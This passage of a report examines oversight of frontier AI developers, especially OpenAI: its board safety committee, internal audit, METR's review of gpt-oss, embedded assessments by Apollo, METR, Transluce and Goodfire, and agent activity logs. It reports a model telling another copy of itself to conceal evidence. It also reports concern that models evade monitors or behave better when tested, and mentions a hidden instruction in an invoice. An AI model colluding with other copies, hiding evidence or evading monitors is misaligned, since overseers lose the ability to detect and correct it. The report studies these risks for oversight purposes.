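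The committee consists of part-time directors. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to manage its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description leaves out the nonprofit's power to stop a release on safety grounds, although Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers.

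The overlap between the boards was another concern. At the time of the breach, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. On September 9, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano can attend the company's board meetings as an observer but cannot vote. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, describes the appointment as the bare minimum under the agreement with California, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

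Christiano brings expertise that a part-time committee needs, but one more director cannot replace staff who can read logs and interview engineers. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He did not present his arrival as a reason to trust the company, and he wanted the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

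Other disputes concern the people who supply the committee with information. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as a team. For the committee, it matters more whether the same number of people still do the assessments and whether they can report bad news.

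OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and unsure of the rules. They are interested parties, and OpenAI allegedly dismissed them for sharing confidential information with an AI safety firm. But their complaint is directly relevant to internal review, because a channel for reporting violations is of little use if staff are afraid to use it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, a Turkish news report based on the Wall Street Journal, quotes a company spokesperson as fully agreeing with the letter's proposals, including safety checks by independent organisations, but this response largely fails to address the complaint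 about fear.

In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety. The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, but if the number is roughly right, it would be useful to know how many reached the committee.

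#### Which framework counts

Not For Private Gain also criticises the Frontier Governance Framework as a weaker copy of the older policy. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the newer framework, so the company may have made its strictest commitments in the older policy, which is harder to enforce.

The coalition somewhat overstates the difference between OpenAI's earlier commitment to work with outside evaluators and the newer wording that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. The earlier commitment was also conditional, applying if OpenAI thought a deployment warranted deeper testing and when such testing was available and feasible. There is a clearer difference in who decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The Preparedness Framework assigns that assessment to the Safety Advisory Group, while the governance framework mentions the group mainly as a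 source of recommendations.

The older policy was also out of date. In it, OpenAI said it expected to add to the framework before any model reached "Critical", the highest capability level. By September 2026, the company had placed its Astra model at that level for cyberattacks, but the coalition found that the framework had not been updated since April 2025. The framework also did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

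OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the breach and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The ideal, which OpenAI calls an aspiration for now, is a "safety case", a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power.

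A safety case would give the committee something specific to examine and reject. It would also make the committee's lack of staff more obvious, because a few part-time directors would struggle to test a long technical argument written by the company's own engineers.

### Missing reviews and unpublished reviews

The public record does not show whether the committee reviewed the warning signs before the breach. The committee may never have heard about them, or it may have discussed them in private and accepted the risk.

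Each possibility calls for a different correction. If nobody told the committee, OpenAI needs a rule about which incidents staff must report and how quickly. If the committee knew and judged the risk acceptable, its members may need more expertise or better evidence. If the committee asked for changes that OpenAI didn't make, the company's follow-up needs to improve.

Not For Private Gain handles this uncertainty well in its assessment of 20 commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general. It rates five as compliant and another eight as only "presumed compliant", because there was no sign of a breach but little public evidence to check. For example, OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with the offices of the attorneys general, but neither side publishes the dates or contents of the meetings. The officials may therefore know much more about the committee's work than the public does.

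Someone inside OpenAI could probably settle the matter quickly from the committee's minutes and briefing papers. Outsiders would need OpenAI to publish at least when the committee learned of each serious incident and what it decided. This information would reveal few technical secrets, and the coalition has asked OpenAI to include it in the yearly report the company must publish on progress towards its mission.

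Companies can choose to publish internal reviews. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its internal stress-testing team's review of a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. It also had an outside organisation review the report.

### The case for an internal audit unit

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for compliance reviews and security audits, but it does not describe an internal audit unit that reports to the board on the company's safety controls as a whole. Such a unit could do much of the work that part-time directors cannot. Schuett proposed internal audit for AI developers in 2024, and Gomez and colleagues worked out the practical choices in December 2025.

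Under commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, a company that signs the Code must decide and document who is responsible for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risk. The results must go to its management body or an equivalent such as the board, which is responsible for oversight. The company can choose the assessor, such as an internal audit unit or an outside firm. At OpenAI, the board of the Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

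Internal auditors could examine the model, the systems around it, or the decisions that people make about it. A governance audit at OpenAI might check whether leaders received the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation before approving a release. A system audit might test whether monitoring software runs everywhere it should. This would have been valuable before July, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach.

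Gomez and colleagues warn against relying on governance audits alone. Before its large data breach in 2017, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it failed to repair known software vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. Audits of systems are also limited, because they can show that a company would notice an attempt to trick its model but not how often such attempts succeed.

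#### Who does the auditing

In-house auditors can work with sensitive material within the company's existing security and can follow a correction for months, but outsiders may feel that the company is judging its own work. The most knowledgeable candidates also tend to come from the safety and engineering teams, and Gomez and colleagues recommend a waiting period before such people audit controls they recently helped design.

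An outside provider can start sooner and brings experience from other companies, but it may want to sell the developer consultancy or software, which gives it a reason to keep managers happy. The mixed arrangement that Gomez and colleagues prefer, with an internal head of audit who brings in specialists, reduces these problems but requires more coordination. If nobody settles who is responsible for a finding, both sides may assume that the other is checking the correction.

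A company can also change who does its internal audits as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced the work in 2018, later combined internal and external staff, and was doing most of it in-house by 2024.

#### How often to audit

Internal auditors' usual schedule is slow for AI. They typically examine high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three could appear between yearly audits.

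| Frequency | Best use, according to Gomez and colleagues | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Governance and stable systems | Findings may be out of date long before the next audit |
| Every three or six months | The highest-risk areas, or repeated checks after a serious incident | Takes a lot of time from auditors and the staff they question |
| Unscheduled, over six to eight weeks | A new risk or an unexpected event | Gives only limited assurance and disrupts other work |
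| Continuous and automated | Access controls, logs and monitoring | Expensive to build, and the audit software itself needs checking |

Even a quick review takes about half of the 110 days between major models. Adding more audits does not always improve safety, because safety staff who spend every week answering auditors have less time for safety work.

A continuous audit of the purchasing agent could be a program that compares each day's bank payments with the approvals. It would probably have caught the first of the 14 unapproved payments within a day. However, a software update could disable this program, as an earlier update disabled the approval check.

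#### Access and the level of assurance

An internal auditor can promise only as much assurance as the available information supports. Sharing organisation charts and policies poses little security risk, but they mainly show what the company intends to do. Gomez and colleagues therefore think auditors also need interviews, incident records, logs and test results, even though these can expose weaknesses. They cite audits of Boeing during the 737 MAX crisis, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

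The most sensitive material could let a thief copy a model or help an attacker get around its safeguards. A company can limit this danger by giving auditors access for a fixed time in a secure room and recording everything they do. If it still refuses to share the technical evidence, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check. This would stop a company from getting a reassuring audit by withholding the logs.

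There is little evidence on how well internal audit works in AI companies. Gomez and colleagues rely on professional standards, reasoning and experience in other industries, and do not measure whether audits reduced risk at any AI developer. In 2025 they found little sign that existing checks of these companies covered governance across the whole organisation. The Boeing and Equifax cases are also mixed evidence. They show that a review can uncover a gap between rules and practice, but that written controls do not guarantee anybody will find the gap in time. The better argument for trying internal audit is that it could answer open questions, such as whether an advisory group's recommendations change decisions.

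### Reviews by deploying organisations

Organisations that only use AI face different rules. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 for US federal agencies. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which includes the results of a review by someone not directly involved in developing the system. The agency must also monitor the system after deployment.

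This internal review produces a written result, but the reviewer works for the same agency as the people who want the system. The memorandum defines "high-impact" by what a system does, so the definition can include agents. An agent that decided who received a disability benefit would almost certainly be high-impact, while one that bought the agency's office chairs probably would not be, even if it spent much more money.

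Banks have a longer tradition of checking models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance asking banks to have models validated by people who were not responsible for building or using them and had no stake in the result. Validators were to have enough standing to make the bank change a model, and internal audit was to check whether the whole process worked. The three lines model separates doing, checking and auditing in a similar way.

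The guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. That definition fits a credit score better than it fits an agent that reads an invoice, chooses an account and sends a payment, because the agent's main danger may be its permissions rather than a wrong estimate. A bank could validate the fraud score that the agent uses but never check whether the agent can pay without approval.

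The invented company is neither a federal agency nor a bank, so its board would have to create a similar duty itself. The board could require someone outside the purchasing department to review the agent whenever it receives a new tool, a higher spending limit or a major software update. The developer's reviewers would not know about these changes. The January update removed the approval check without changing the model, so only a review inside the purchasing company could have caught the removal before the first payment went out.

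## Outside audits and embedded assessments of AI companies

The invented company can inspect its own payment tool, but it must rely on others to look inside the model behind its purchasing agent. The model's developer decides which outsiders may do that, what they see and often what they may publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, mostly works with the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, and the developer took part in 12 of them. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test.

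### Four levels of assurance

Outside reviews differ greatly in how much the reviewer takes on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell the difference:

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor examines | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies | Mainly the properties of one system | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
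| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states | More non-public information, and risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a materially significant deception | At least as much as at AAL-3, with enough proof to rule out such deception | Not yet feasible |

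Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues accept that some of this is too sensitive to hand over. They suggest showing it only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it for the auditors.

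They consider the top two levels out of reach for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and pilot projects to change that. To rule out deception about the purchasing agent's $5,000 rule, an auditor would have to know that nobody had deleted log entries and that no second copy of the agent was running elsewhere in the company. This would be harder to establish at an AI developer, which has far more machines and may be running models that no outsider has heard of.

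The levels are a proposal, not an industry standard. The many co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess OpenAI. These organisations know the practical obstacles better than most people, but they would also gain work and access if developers followed the advice.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

An outside review in 2025 followed the sequence of recommendation, response and check more closely than most. OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. To find out how dangerous others could make it, the company retrained the model for harmful purposes itself and tested whether it reached the "High" danger threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks.

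METR reviewed the method but did not repeat the experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that such experiments need equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the large AI developers have.

OpenAI limited recommendations to better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities and additional tests. Each recommendation also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a different model, o4-mini, after similar retraining. METR and other outside reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

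METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. They went to OpenAI's researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI told METR which ones it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR then compared the published paper with its list:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
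| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Protective measures | 1 | 0 | None was urgent |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR classed the sixth urgent recommendation as partially addressed, which may explain the difference of one.

Some of the changes were substantial. METR had paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three of the four biology tests, so a model that also passed ProtocolQA could have changed the decision. OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version of the test because the old one had overstated their performance. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the harmful retraining as practice material.

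#### The missing threshold

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for rating a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it used a "holistic process" that considered test results, possible attacks and available safeguards. METR raised the point again after reading the published paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them.

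This was probably the most important gap, because the experiments were meant to show whether the model reached that threshold. METR could improve the measurement but could not check OpenAI's conclusion against a stated criterion. A reviewer at the purchasing company would be in the same position if they could count the unapproved payments but were not told the spending limit. OpenAI later wrote that the reviewers had pointed out gaps relevant to its decision and that it had addressed them. That account is fair about the tests but overstates what OpenAI did about the criteria.

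#### Terms of publication

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to send its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. Its original text compared OpenAI's early draft with the published paper on the criteria for "High". OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference to the draft because it considers drafts confidential. Readers therefore cannot see how OpenAI's text changed on the one urgent point the two sides had not settled.

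OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under these terms, assessors need written approval before publishing, and must keep the agreement's terms and the outputs of unreleased models confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all assessors, though it reports that some decline, and payment never depends on the result. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

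### Why assessors want to work inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A developer's own staff may use a model long before the public does, so damage can occur before the test begins. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a test of the finished model cannot assess, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. Models may also notice they are being tested and behave better than usual.

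METR (2026) ran into a related problem when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving in internal use, and the company shared these incidents with METR, including some in which the model had tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR credited OpenAI for the monitoring, but warned that a later model with far fewer incidents could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid the monitors. Conventional pre-release tests cannot distinguish a model that misbehaves less from one that hides its misbehavior better, and METR concluded that doing so would take deep access to internal systems.

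An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works temporarily inside a company, with access to its systems and records. The idea gained support after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

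Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and publish the result. Apollo warns that placing assessors inside a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when it makes decisions.

### OpenAI's four assessments

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models. Goodfire is a research lab that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

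The agreements differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring, agreed in outline | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
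| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their unedited written reasoning, selected tests, and transcripts | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

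OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out common protocols, including ones for a secure workplace on the company's premises, disputes, conflicts of interest and waiting periods. The protocols on conflicts and waiting periods match safeguards that Brundage and colleagues had proposed, but the agreements lack the standard terms the group also wanted.

#### Scope and access

Apollo's pilot is the longest whose length is public. Six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is at most 24 person-months of work.

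They will test four claims: that training did not reward a model for undermining its controls, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third is the hardest to support. A few examples would disprove it, but Apollo would need good coverage of everything the models had done inside the company to confirm it.

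OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which draws on TechCrunch. The promise is welcome but difficult to enforce, because much of what happens inside an AI developer could count as intellectual property, and an assessor cannot easily judge the reason for withholding a record without seeing it.

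*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can ask for more access as they work. OpenAI decides on each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

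METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities and change its experiments, but only for the selected training run and within the agreed access. It will look at saved versions of the model from different points in training, and at failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The selected run is the largest, which makes sense because a serious problem is likely to matter most there. However, METR's first assessment will provide little information about smaller runs or how staff use other models.

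Goodfire's work resembles a consultant's more than an auditor's. The company will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire can still help OpenAI, and its refusal suggests that it wants to stay independent, but a company that has received such an offer is an awkward choice as an outside judge.

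#### Staff interviews and company attestation

Apollo's staff may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and they can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. This prevents an employee from casually revealing a trade secret, but it also discourages anyone who wants to report a problem without a manager finding out.

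A second restriction is that Apollo may publish information from a conversation only if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI provides a formal company attestation that the information is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose the purchasing company had agreed to the same terms, and an engineer told the assessor that the approval check was off for a whole weekend in February. The assessor could look for the gap in the log and in the bank's records, and publish it if the records agreed. Without such records, the assessor would have to ask the company to confirm the gap. If the company declined, the report could mention the refusal but not what the engineer said.

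Attestation has some value, since a company that signs a false statement takes a larger risk than one whose employee makes a careless remark. It also spares employees from having to vouch for a claim in public. But the evidence is still the company's own statement, and approval takes time. Apollo also needs OpenAI's agreement to report what several members of staff said in separate interviews, whereas the reviewer in an ordinary audit can report this and let readers weigh it.

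#### Redaction and publication

Apollo plans two reports, one on what training rewards and one on tests, internal use and detection. Both are to cover its methods and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It calls these rights to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the pilot.

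Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may ask Transluce to cut intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These terms are better than the ones METR had in 2025, when OpenAI asked it to remove a passage on a disputed point. But they may not help readers much if the only evidence of a serious problem is cut, because the company can then easily dispute the finding.

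Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This removes much of the benefit that Apollo and METR expect from working inside a company, since the damage they worry about could come from an unreleased model. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the power to halt a release but may have no staff to test OpenAI's reply to the findings.

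#### Disputes and payment

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee, which lets it bypass the managers whose decision it is disputing. All of them are part of OpenAI or its parent, however, and the procedure does not provide for an appeal to a regulator or independent arbitrator.

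Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat factory audits, where the plants paid auditors who needed their business. OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. Another conflict remains because the assessors depend on OpenAI for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be agreed. An assessor that wants good terms for that assessment has a reason not to upset the company during the pilot.

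### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded evaluators access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The November terms do not match that promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. For example, an OpenAI researcher can normally talk to colleagues without checking whether they are on a list.

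The promise of "employee-like" access was vague, since a company does not show everything to every employee. METR gave it a more practical meaning in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted assessors to have, ideally, the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI has therefore not yet delivered what Altman announced, even by this narrower standard.

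According to ITPro, OpenAI says the assessments support its promise of independent safety assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in late September. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments may well satisfy the accord, but points out that OpenAI's announcement does not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He welcomes the pilot assessments because nobody forced OpenAI to start them, and hopes they will lead to the access Altman described.

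The two companies are difficult to compare because they have different kinds of public records. OpenAI's assessors have published many of their terms but no results yet, while outside work on Anthropic has already produced results. METR took part in an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model in September, and in early November it published a report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings worried people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation. Publishing a report this uncomfortable for Anthropic is a good sign of METR's independence, but it does not establish that Anthropic's evaluators have the same access as employees. To judge that, readers would need terms as detailed as Transluce's, including whom the evaluators may interview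 and what Anthropic may remove.

### Objections and replies

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help outsiders notice what they have overlooked. None of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' messages to each other on Slack. Those messages could show, for instance, that engineers knew about a fault weeks before anyone officially recorded it.

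OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and request formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

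These statements are compatible with the criticism, because an assessor can have deep access to a model's training records and still be unable to read what the engineers wrote about them. The records are probably the better source for METR's question about behaviour in one training run. Finding out whether managers ignored a warning would require messages and unrestricted conversations, and none of the four tasks covers that question directly.

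OpenAI also has a legitimate reason for caution. CNA reports that AI companies fear assessors might carry trade secrets to competitors, and an assessor may well work for several developers. Supervised workplaces and company devices remove much of that risk, so it is a weaker reason to stop assessors from reading, on those devices, messages that thousands of employees can read.

Mother Jones argues more broadly that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what assessors examine and sets different terms for each of them. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its description of the limits largely agrees with what the assessors have published. Different terms are not always a weakness, since METR does not need the same records as Transluce, but they become one when readers see four familiar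 names under one heading and assume that each assessor checked the whole company.

In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. That could happen, but the limits weaken a clean result more than a bad one. If Apollo finds a model undermining its monitors in the records OpenAI selected, the selection does little to weaken that finding. A problem could still exist in records outside the agreed models or periods, however, even if Apollo finds nothing. A clean report would therefore deserve only limited confidence, and the most useful part of it would be Apollo's list of questions it could not assess.

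#### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, allegedly for sharing confidential information. The dismissal also matters for the assessments because the three researchers say it left former colleagues afraid to speak.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) sides with the researchers and argues that the dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves. He helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he is also an advocate.

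Both accounts could be true. A company may dismiss people for breaking a confidentiality rule, and their colleagues may then be afraid to raise concerns that the rule permits. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what information the three shared, whether it concerned a danger, and whether they had first tried a permitted channel.

For the embedded assessments, the effect on the remaining staff matters more than who was right. An employee who has just watched three colleagues leave may not tell Apollo about a worry if Apollo then has to inform OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the assessments unacceptable. OpenAI could easily reduce the problem by letting any employee speak to an assessor in private, while keeping the attestation rule for what the assessor publishes. Trade secrets would still be protected, because the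 assessors are bound by confidentiality and cannot publish the conversation without OpenAI's statement or independent proof.

### What the law requires

OpenAI's assessments are done under contracts, so the company could end or narrow them when those contracts run out. The White House Accord commits the companies to outside assessment of their safety controls, but it is voluntary, and an assessor whom a company turned away could not use it in court.

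The EU has the strongest power to compel access. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For such an evaluation, it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the developer to correct a breach, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

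The Commission's power to examine models is closer to a government inspection than to an embedded assessment. The Commission can use it when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk, but it does not have to examine every model on a schedule. The EU's Code of Practice covers more routine checks. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

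American state law relies more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors and to report how involved those assessors were with a new model. A developer can comply by describing a very limited role for them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. An outside assessor could use those reports to decide what to examine, but would still need the developer's permission to get access to the company.

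## Agent activity logs and how far a reviewer can trust them

Internal auditors, outside firms and embedded assessors depend on an agent's activity log, because nobody watches most of its work as it happens. The software that writes the log usually belongs to the organisation under review, so a reviewer needs to know whether the log records every action, and in enough detail to reconstruct it.

### What a log needs to contain

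For the purchasing agent's $7,200 payment, a useful set of entries could look like this:

| Item | Entry for the payment | What the reviewer could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The employee's request and the system prompt in force that day | Whether anybody asked for the purchase |
| Versions | The model version and the payment tool's version of January 8 | Whether the software update caused the fault |
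| Permissions | The agent may pay up to $5,000 without approval | Whether the payment broke the rule |
| Tool call | The payee, amount and invoice number sent to the payment tool | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | "Paid", with the bank's reference number | Whether money left the company |
| Approval | None; otherwise the approver's name, the payee and the amount | Whether a person agreed to this payment |
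| Time | The time of every step, taken from one clock | Whether an approval came before the payment |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar design with eight fields per event. The log records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, since the software in between can change the action. It also lists the documents the agent had read, which would help a reviewer trace a payment back to a hidden instruction in an invoice.

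Bindschaedler and his co-authors leave the model's written reasoning out of their design, while Ezell and colleagues would keep it. Bindschaedler and his co-authors object that reasoning differs between models, that it can contain sensitive material, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to record it. A reviewer can check the $5,000 rule without the reasoning, but would probably want it to find out why the agent split an order into two payments.

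Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. In a test on artificial data, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched by field for safety checks and delegated tasks, and every result was relevant. With a plain text search, only 1.3% of the results for safety checks and 7.7% of those for delegated tasks were relevant.

### Logging duties and their dates

The EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Article 12* will require these systems to be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

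Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Providers and deployers must both keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws can change the period.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028. In the Omnibus, the Council of the EU and the Parliament justify the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards.

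Two logging standards are in development. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. Neither was final by late September, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026).

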